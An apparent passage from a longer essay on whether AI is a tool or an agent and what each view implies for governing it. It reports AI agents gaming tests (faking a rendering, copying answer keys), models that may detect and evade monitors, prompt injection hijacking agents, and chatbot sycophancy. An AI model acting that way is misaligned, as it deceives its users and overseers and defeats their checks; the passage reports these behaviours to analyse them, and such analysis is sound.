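A matchlock did nothing until somebody pulled the trigger, but an AI agent can work for hours after a single instruction, and the person who gave the instruction may never learn which steps it took. Several writers still see AI as a tool like any other, including some who expect it to change the world greatly.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known recent case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have major effects.

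Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it. As a description, it means that people direct AI, and that its benefits and harms arise when people use it. As a recommendation, it means that people should keep control of AI. Someone could accept the recommendation but reject the description, since a person who thinks people are losing control of AI agents has even more reason to want that control restored.

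Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve. Companies have to turn new methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Similarly, nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, the benefit of electric motors hardly showed in productivity figures, because owners had yet to redesign their factories around production lines.

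Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that people will stay in control of AI far more capable than today's. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that a capable enough system will acquire power, so they try to make sure it has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from acquiring power, using methods known to engineers. They can give an agent access only to the files it needs, set a monitor to alert a person when something looks odd, and add a circuit breaker that halts the system when it crosses a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every step, because that person would start approving steps without reviewing them, or the company would lose to a rival with fewer checks.

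They expect market forces to encourage most of this, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a news feed caused a particular harm. They leave out military AI, although armies are under the most pressure to accept a risky system before an enemy does.

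The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its impacts arrive gradually. This is a fair criticism of their argument about speed. Tractors replaced American farm horses even though the change took about forty years. But their argument about control rests on access limits and circuit breakers, which could work whether AI spreads quickly or slowly. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says that a reader can accept one argument without the other.

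### AI as a market or a library

*AI as Social Technology* (2026), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, is mostly descriptive. It compares large AI models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a census condenses a population into categories that an official can use. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text, so its users are dealing indirectly with the people who wrote the text. Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to think such models are on their way to becoming self-motivated agents.

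Every summary of this kind leaves something out, and some people lose as a result. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to raise its grade. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar disputes, in which the losers know that something has happened to them but can't say what.

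Farrell and Shalizi make few predictions, but their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear. Chinese leaders, for example, have judged provincial officials by economic statistics, and the officials have learned to improve the statistics. If the leaders turn to AI summaries of internal documents, officials can start writing the documents with the summaries in mind. Farrell and Shalizi recommend that social scientists and computer scientists study these effects together as they happen.

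The comparison of AI to a market is a good reply to the claim that a language model must have plans of its own. But it is weak support for the tool view, because nobody controls a market. A farmer ruined by a fall in the price of wheat has nobody in charge of the price to appeal to. If AI is like a market, it could escape everyone's control without having any goals. Farrell and Shalizi themselves write that markets and bureaucracies look monstrous to the people they harm.

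In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, disputes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas. She reserves the word for beings that act with forethought and intention and can reflect on what they do, which in her view current machines cannot. She rejects the idea of AI as either a competitor or a collaborator. She thinks it should remain a tool under human control, and warns that people could become dependent on it.

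Although its title is about what AI is, much of the essay is about what AI should be. The definition settles who deserves blame, since it makes no sense to blame a thing that has no intentions, but it doesn't settle who has control. A landmine has no forethought, yet it can go off without anyone's command. Engineers use "agent" in a weaker sense, which can apply to a program that doesn't reflect on anything.

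### Why tools became agents

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought it had overlooked an obvious safeguard, which he called tool AI. A tool AI works out which action would best serve some goal and displays the answer, along with the reasons and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. Google Maps, for example, finds a better route than its user could, but the user decides whether to drive it.

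Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied a month later that Google Maps is safe largely because it considers only routes, and a driver can see at a glance whether a route is sensible. A system that planned a new medicine or an economic policy would propose things whose consequences no reader could check. If a plan was bad in a way its readers couldn't see, they would approve it and carry it out themselves.

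The independent writer Gwern Branwen added an economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), where "want" is figurative, as it is in Kevin Kelly's title. Branwen argued that waiting for a person slows a system down, so a firm that lets its system act on its own will outcompete one that doesn't. He also thought agents would become more capable, because a system that can choose which data to study and which experiments to run learns more from the same effort. On this argument, tool AI would last only if everyone refrained from letting AI systems act on their own.

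Chatbots at first seemed to support Karnofsky's view, since they answered a question and stopped. Then developers connected the models to web browsers and computer terminals, let them read the results of their own actions, and trained them on long tasks. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), recalls that in late 2023 Anthropic's Claude could not search the internet. Two years later, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire office chat program.

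The demand that Branwen predicted is visible at OpenAI. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at outside customers' prices in October, 62% more than in September. A tenth of the researchers used $23,000 worth or more a day.

Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents survives as a setting that users can change. A programmer can have an agent ask permission for each change, or let it work and review the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about rubber stamps explains why people choose the second option. Although they see AI as normal technology, they agree with Branwen on this point. Companies turned tools into agents without inventing a new kind of machine, by adding one permission at a time because customers would pay for it. That was a human decision, though no single company could have prevented the change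 by refusing.

### How much an agent can do alone

How much work people can leave to AI agents depends on what the agents can finish unaided. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed a measure of this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's "time horizon" is how long people need for the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

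In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

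Models do worse when no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is hard when experts disagree about what is correct or take months to find out.

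The research group Epoch AI got a similar result in November 2026 when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better human work. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

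OpenAI's figures can be roughly compared with METR's. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. So they had about an even chance of completing a real task that would take a person two or three hours, while METR's figure for the best public models was 27 hours. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

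Naam is right about the gap. A test comes with complete instructions and a clear end point, while a real task often depends on something a colleague said last week. But the lower figure is rising too. In March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and their success rate doubled in seven months. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

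For now, people decide what is worth doing and whether the result is good, partly because models are bad at both. A worker who keeps a job because a machine can't yet do it is in a weaker position than one whose job is protected by law. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, so their case can't depend on what models do badly today and has to rest on the limits people place on agents.

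### Whether one agent is a tool

A carpenter can see whether a hammer has driven the nail in, but someone who gives an AI agent a day's work may get back a result that only looks finished. The usual name for this is reward hacking. Developers train a model by scoring its work, and a trick that fools the scorer scores as high as honest work, so the model can learn to look for the answer key or copy a competitor's entry. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* (2026) describes an agent that used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

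Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has measured rates of such cheating across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Cheating rates were higher on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5, the most honest model on it, cheated 11% of the time, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. Grok cheated 78% of the time. The tests use different scenarios, so neither shows how often an agent would cheat on a real task such as preparing a tax return, but both found very large differences between companies' models.

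Those differences are evidence for a modest version of the tool view. If cheating came with intelligence, the most capable models would cheat most, but on Gray Swan's test some of the strongest cheated least. Developers can apparently do a lot to reduce cheating. A company that sells an agent that cheats half the time is as responsible for the cheating as the shopkeeper is for the studs in her doorway. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that users can sometimes help with an instruction such as "Do your own work."

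The same figures weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so they argue that an agent that took orders too literally would never be given important work. Yet customers can buy models that cheat in half of a tester's scenarios. The scenarios are designed to tempt a model, and cheating by office software is less alarming than theft by a robot. But a faked result is also harder to notice than a theft, and the customer may never discover it.

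Low scores also need some caution, because a model that behaved well only when tested would get a misleadingly low score. Mazeika says that models can work out that someone is monitoring them, and that training may accidentally teach them to evade the monitor because evasion is the quickest way to get the reward. He says that people who worry about AI had discussed this for years, but that it was "mainly theoretical until recently".

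An agent can also follow instructions from someone other than its user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Gray Swan found that such attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.3% of the time against the best of Google's models and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. A successful attacker takes control of the agent from the user. An attacker can also take control of a lock that works through a website, but not of a hammer.

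A single agent today is still a tool in the sense that matters for responsibility. People built it and started it, and the user can stop it, limit its access or buy a better one. But directing it takes more than giving it an order. In this respect it is more like a ridden horse than a hammer, though a rider can feel the horse hesitate through the reins, while an agent may give no sign that it has taken a shortcut. Its user therefore keeps control only by checking the work. A manager who gives a hundred tasks as tempting as Gray Swan's to an agent with a 4% cheating rate has about four bad results to find, without knowing which they are.

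### Whether a society that uses AI can still steer it

The computer scientist Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if every AI agent did exactly what its owner asked and none rebelled or sought power.

They argue that these institutions serve people partly because people vote and shop, and partly because the institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a firm needs workers, so neither can ignore them for long. If AI did the work more cheaply, this need would fade, even if everyone could still vote. Suppose a government that now gets most of its money from taxes on wages came to get most of it from a few AI companies. Its ministers would have less reason to care whether the rest of the population was healthy, educated or content. Critics of oil-rich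 states have long made the same complaint, that rulers who get their money from oil can neglect their people.

Kulveit and colleagues think that each of these changes would make the others harder to resist. People might turn to the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use those profits to influence the state and public opinion, which would let them replace more workers. Any firm or country that held out would lose ground to those that didn't. Like Winner's herders, people might understand what they had lost only when they could no longer get it back.

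Part of the answer is the reply economists gave Leontief, that people, unlike horses, can own property and vote. Kulveit and colleagues could respond that property and votes protect people only as well as the institutions that uphold them, and that AI might weaken those institutions. A country would therefore have to spread ownership widely before that happened.

Another reply is that AI itself would help. Advisers who were cleverer than any lobbyist and really on people's side would warn them of the danger early. This seems to address ignorance but not competition. An excellent adviser would have told a mill owner to buy the faster loom, since his rival was about to buy one. Good advisers would also have to make agreements easier, by finding terms both sides could accept or checking whether anyone was cheating. The main dispute is probably whether AI makes agreements easier faster than it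 makes competition fiercer, and there is hardly any evidence on this.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect job losses, inequality, concentrated power and weaker democracy, and they think these risks are far more important than a machine takeover if AI is a normal technology. But they see AI as amplifying people who pursue their own interests, and they think this is unlikely to end humanity's control of its future. On their account, whoever owns the systems remains in charge. A worker who owns no shares may see little difference between losing influence to machines and losing it to the machines' owners, but the remedy is different, because people have taken power back from owners before.

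Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners would eventually lose out, because firms whose owners overrule better-informed systems will do worse than firms whose owners don't. This goes further than the evidence. Many very rich families overrule their fund managers and remain very rich. Farrell and Shalizi's provincial officials also give reason for doubt, because people whose careers depend on a system tend to find ways to bend it.

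Most institutions still need people. The Center for AI Safety tests AI agents on real projects from freelance websites, and the best agents did passable work on about a fifth of them in the autumn of 2026, up from 2.5% a year earlier. A society that gave up AI agents now would lose a good deal, but much less than if it gave up electricity or wheat. So society doesn't depend on AI the way the old man depends on his walking stick, and gradual disempowerment is an undated prediction about where the trend leads. The prediction would be better supported if governments came to depend on AI companies for much of their revenue, or if courts and ministries could no longer work when AI systems broke down.

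Some people already rely heavily on AI agents. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for another three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

### Whether people still direct AI research

Butler pointed out in 1863 that machines could not build or mend themselves, so they depended on people. This is becoming less true at the companies that make AI. Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of the company's code (The Decoder, 2026).

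Claude can write code without deciding what to write, just as a bricklayer can lay every brick of a house he didn't design. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how much of the research Claude directs.

METR spent eleven weeks inside the company studying a related question, whether AI is speeding up AI development. Its best guess was that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI, Rodriguez reports. By that estimate, Anthropic without its AI would have improved its models perhaps 15 to 20% faster than the year before. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought that new staff or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that neither could account for why it lasted.

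These figures cover only tasks that are easy to measure. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, the most important number in the report, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on it.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI accelerates the development of later AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie mostly outside the technology, in hospitals, courts and offices that change slowly. But a footnote to their guide says their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong "if RSI is achieved". RSI hasn't been fully achieved. OpenAI writes that people are still central to its research, and results from METR and Epoch AI suggest this is because models do badly at judgements such as choosing a promising direction.

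The tool view is weaker when an AI company uses its own model for research than it is for a single agent. Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come between a new method and the wider economy. The company doesn't have to persuade a hospital or satisfy a regulator, and the users are the people who know the model best. Agents at OpenAI went from 13% to 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks between March and October, whereas factories needed forty years to make good use of electric motors.

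Faults could also pass from one model to the next. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which AI develops its own successors and only computing power limits the pace. The company was unsure whether anyone could keep such systems aligned with human aims, and warned that rare misbehaviour might become more frequent and less well understood. If a model that cheats on 4% of tempting tasks also writes the tests for its successor, some of those tests may be faked. Researchers can still read the tests, but that would use up time the model was meant to save.

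Each company could still stop, since its managers choose the projects, pay for the computers and can take the agents away tomorrow. But no company can stop the research as a whole on its own, and one that gave up its agents would expect to fall behind within months. Its researchers are in the position of Butler's mill owner, except that the agents are also helping to design their successors.

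## What each view implies for governing advanced AI

An AI company that gives up its agents falls behind its rivals, but a government can impose the same rule on every company in its territory, much as the Swedish parliament moved every driver to the other side of the road. The rule it should choose depends partly on whether it sees technology as a tool under human control or as a force of its own.

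If people control AI, governments should concentrate on how people use it and on who pays when it hurts someone. If AI becomes harder to control as it spreads, rules on use will come too late, and governments have to act early on how companies develop it. If nobody can change the direction AI takes, governments can only prepare for what is coming or help it arrive sooner. Few people rely on just one of these premises, and some who share a premise want very different policies.

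### Rules for a tool

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, have worked out policies for the tool view in unusual detail. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists the parties who might control an AI system, from governments at the top, through the companies that train models and those that build products on them, down to individual users. They would usually leave control as low on that list as possible.

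Their main recommendation is resilience, which means making a society better able to absorb harm and recover from it. A terrorist who gets a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot still needs the materials, specialised equipment and the knowledge to handle them. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which works just as well whether the recipe came from a chatbot or a library.

"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, the strategy of limiting how many people can get powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. It argues that the methods are already widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need increasingly intrusive powers to enforce the limits. It also argues that nonproliferation would leave a few companies supplying everyone, so a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products,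 just as flaws in Microsoft Windows left many computers open to worms in the 2000s.

They are lukewarm about liability. Courts can act on harms that nobody predicted, but it is often hard to prove what caused a harm, and fear of damages can keep useful products off the market. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument doesn't count against laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

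The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the economy but thinks that AI's dangers could justify "extraordinary" regulation. They replied in May 2026 with a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, or if it burdens people who didn't directly cause the harm. They argue that limiting what AI companies may release burdens toolmakers for the crimes of a few users.

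This argument relies on the neutrality thesis more than necessary. The criminal is to blame for the crime, but the company chose how strong the model's safeguards would be and can be held responsible for that choice, just as the shopkeeper is responsible for the studs in her doorway.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to protect jobs, but they concede that it doesn't protect computer networks, because hackers can use a new model without first reorganising a workplace. They also expect that dangerous capabilities will "inevitably" become widely available within months of first appearing. Here they reason as determinists do, since they think nobody can stop the spread and advise people to adapt to it. If they are right, people have little control over who gets AI, even though they control what they do with it themselves.

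### A person in the loop

People who think of AI as a tool often want the law to require that a person supervise it. Dan Davies, who writes about finance and management, explains why in *a bad tool always blames the workman* (2026). He imagines a macro, a recorded sequence of commands in an office program, that emails his friends for help with some code, runs whatever they send back, and emails them again if it doesn't work. If a chatbot replaces the friends, the macro is an AI agent. Nobody would sympathise with Davies if the macro wrecked his employer's computers, and he thinks companies whose agents have gone wrong made the same mistake: they let a program run too many times without asking anyone. He admits that the solution isn't simple, because no one oversees the world's computers as an IT department oversees a company's, and people would lose far more from a ban on agents than from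 a ban on his macro.

A law that requires human supervision of AI can fail if the supervisor has no power. Techdirt's *How To Think About AI* (2026) borrows the writer Cory Doctorow's distinction between a "centaur", a person helped by a machine, and a "reverse centaur", a person who serves the machine. One example of a reverse centaur is a delivery driver whose van has cameras that watch his eyes and report him for looking the wrong way. A company could satisfy a poorly written law by paying a clerk to approve several hundred of an AI system's decisions an hour, and then blame the clerk. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A useful rule would have to give the supervisor enough time to check each decision and the authority to reject it.

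Chinese officials also talk about keeping AI a tool, but draw almost the opposite conclusion from Narayanan and Kapoor. In July 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans") by Wen Ping (2026), a pen name for official commentary. The essay warns that people could become "data nodes" if algorithms distribute information and opportunities in ways the public can neither understand nor question. It recommends ethical review at every stage from research to use, clear legal responsibility for companies, and better public education about AI.

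Wen Ping treats "tool" as something AI ought to be and might stop being, whereas a hammer stays a tool without any law. The essay therefore supports far more regulation than the usual tool view does. But it holds only companies and developers to account, and doesn't mention that a government could also use algorithms that citizens can't question.

### Early limits on development

If a technology is easiest to change before it spreads, as the Collingridge dilemma implies, then waiting for evidence of harm misses the best chance to change it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a version of this view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. He writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely managing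 a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants compulsory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and thinks more dangerous systems might later need stricter rules. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using regulation to protect its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a new one. However, that doesn't show that the tests are a bad idea.

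Other people want to stop building AI altogether. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the correct choice until people know how to make AI safe. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, and that July he announced his own AI company. His change of course shows the problem with a voluntary pause, which puts the developers who observe it at the greatest disadvantage. An effective pause therefore needs a law, and eventually a treaty, because a law in one country doesn't bind developers in another.

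Momentum is a reason to act early, but governments can't infer from it which limits to set, and early on they know least about the effects. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments prepare to regulate before they decide whether to. Governments would write definitions that officials can update without a new law, protect employees who reveal dangers, hire people who can test the most advanced models, and require AI companies to report on those models. Winter and Bullock think the main cost would be to taxpayers, with little effect on innovation. They would start now because building a competent regulator takes a long time, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

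### Adapting or accelerating

Barnett and colleagues think full automation is inevitable and argue that people should speed it up, because it would bring great wealth, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain.

Inevitability alone doesn't support this conclusion. If the people of a coastal town know that the sea will reach it in fifty years, they may build a wall or move inland, but they have no reason to dig a channel and let the water in sooner. Barnett and colleagues therefore also need to show that automation will turn out well. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, objects that they argue at length for inevitability but devote only a paragraph and a half to the benefits. Keller doesn't oppose determinism and believes that how a society produces things largely explains what sort of society it is.

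Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay a technology. A determinist who feared the outcome could use the delay to prepare, for instance by spreading the ownership of AI companies before wages fell. Amodei's economic proposals would also suit this determinist. They include investment accounts for citizens, a stronger safety net, and wage insurance, which usually replaces part of the lost income when someone loses a job and has to take a worse-paid one.

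### The order against Anthropic

In 2026 the American government unintentionally ended up with the licensing that many believers in momentum recommend. President Trump had promised to leave AI companies alone, and his executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the order told the security agencies to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack, and to design a way for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was covered. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

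Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) says that a government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the flaw was less serious than the government did.

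The department lifted the order on 30 June. According to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help the government write standards for future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reverse the decision. At the government's request, OpenAI had released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a general release on 8 July.

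The order met all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's tests for an extraordinary intervention. It acted on a feared harm, it restricted the maker and its customers because of what some other user might do, and Congress had no part in it. It also shows that a government can withdraw a leading AI model worldwide within days, which someone who believed nothing could stop AI would not have expected. But the refusal lasted only eighteen days, and critics complained that the order gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

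Licensing gives someone control over AI, so it matters who has it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that the government finished its "voluntary" framework in August but did not publish it. It warns that under secret rules, a president could let one political party use a new model before an election and keep it from the other. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the framework amounts to compulsory licensing.

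The Center for American Progress would keep the power, because it thinks the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It asks Congress to require public notice of each restriction, let companies challenge it in court, and perhaps reserve the right to overrule it. Those safeguards would also make mistakes easier to correct. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate with the officials who had issued the order.

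### Who answers for a chatbot

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. Their main allegations, listed in Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), are that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and win their trust, and that the chatbot has therefore reinforced delusions, given harmful medical advice, and encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI says it has built protections for different ages, including parental controls, and will keep improving them.

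The states chose laws that partly spare them from proving what a conversation caused. They accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe. A state can usually win such a case by showing that a company misled the public, without proving why a particular person died. The states also call ChatGPT a public nuisance, a term traditionally used for things like blocked roads and polluted water. This claim may be harder to win. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

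People often call a technology "just a tool" when they want to blame its users. In November 2025, OpenAI told a California court that a sixteen-year-old's own "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his suicide. His parents had sued the company, whose terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

Misuse by a customer doesn't excuse a bad design. A court can jail a drunk driver and also order the carmaker to pay damages because the fuel tank caught fire. The states object to ChatGPT's design. They say OpenAI trained it to agree with people, which a lonely teenager can't change by using it more carefully. McLaughlin (2026), in *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*, reports that Florida has gone further and opened a criminal investigation, after ChatGPT gave detailed advice to the suspect in a university shooting. If he is guilty, OpenAI's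 conduct doesn't lessen his guilt, but investigators still have to decide whether anyone at the company broke the law.

The economist Daron Acemoglu uses the same premise to argue for regulation. In *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong* (Project Syndicate), he writes that any technology can do good or harm, so what matters is who controls it, what they want and which rules they have to follow. If a tool has no will of its own, the people behind it are responsible for its effects.

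The states also asked the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. This request has little to do with how teenagers use a chatbot. People who fear technology's momentum recommend this kind of limit on development, but a lawsuit is a poor way to impose it. An order would bind OpenAI and leave its rivals free to continue, and a state judge would have to decide what counts as sharing human values. Still, Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, told reporters that the states had sued because AI companies were otherwise left to police themselves, and Congress hasn't offered him a better way to raise the matter.

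### Rules for autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed negotiations on a rulebook. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an accord instead. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and the members left open whether the rules would be binding.

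After the meeting, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". The complaint is fair, since the talks were in their fourteenth year. But diplomacy fell behind partly because the countries with the most advanced weapons had reasons to go slowly, and the consensus rule let them.

The tool view fits autonomous weapons badly. The International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts them with bullets, which follow a predictable path, because an autonomous weapon may do something its operator didn't expect. A commander who launches one is responsible for it, as an army is responsible for a minefield, but doesn't control whom it kills.

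Most of the conditions that made earlier restraint easier are also missing for these weapons. They could give a country a military advantage, many countries can build them, and cheating would be hard to spot because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

Willing countries could go ahead without the others. In 1996 members of the same convention failed to agree on a ban on landmines that target people, so Canada invited the governments that wanted one to negotiate separately, and they signed a treaty in December 1997. Most countries have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and five countries that border Russia have recently left. A treaty like this can make a weapon disreputable and reduce its use, but countries are least likely to join or stay in it when they expect a war.

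### Saying that AI is inevitable

Calling a technology "just a tool" directs attention to the user, while calling it "inevitable" suggests that there is nothing to discuss. Schneider, in *Shells and peripherals*, quotes Leo Marx's view that treating technology as an agent of change "relieves the citizenry of onerous decision-making obligations". Predictions of disaster can have the same effect. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* points out that determinism can be hopeful or gloomy and tends to make people distrust anyone who expects a different future.

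People who call AI inevitable often also say that regulation would slow it down. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) describes this mood on a Canadian government task force, where only four of the thirty members were there to work on safety. If regulation can slow AI down, people have some control over at least its pace. A more careful version of the argument is that rules in one country would only send the work abroad. That may be true, but it is a reason to seek an agreement with other countries.

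Drago, who calls Barnett and his colleagues' view "technocalvinism", thinks governments have already steered one enormous industry. They subsidised wind and solar power when it was too expensive to compete, because they worried about coal and oil, and it is now often cheaper than either. Barnett and his colleagues accept that people can steer a technology that has substitutes, so the example is consistent with their view, but it shows that policy can produce a substitute.

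Drago also explains how believing that automation is inevitable could help bring it about. Few researchers can advance the most powerful AI, and Meta reportedly offered one of them more than a billion dollars. A company that wants to replace workers needs some of these researchers, and they may be more willing to join if they think someone else will do the work anyway. If enough of them are persuaded to stay away, or to build AI that assists workers instead, full automation will take longer.

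Belief can matter in a race between governments too. In the battleship example, two countries that hold back for ten years and can check on each other annually get 30 each, while a country that cheats gets 22. Suppose A doesn't know whether B will keep its promise or build regardless. If B builds regardless, A gets 20 by building at once and 19 by holding back for a year and then building. By holding back, A therefore risks losing 1 for a chance of gaining 8, so it should hold back unless it thinks the chance that B is sincere is below one in nine. A government that considers the race inevitable puts that chance at zero, so it builds, and B responds by building too, which makes the prediction come true.

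This holds only if each side would notice cheating quickly, so talk of inevitability does the most damage where an agreement could have worked.

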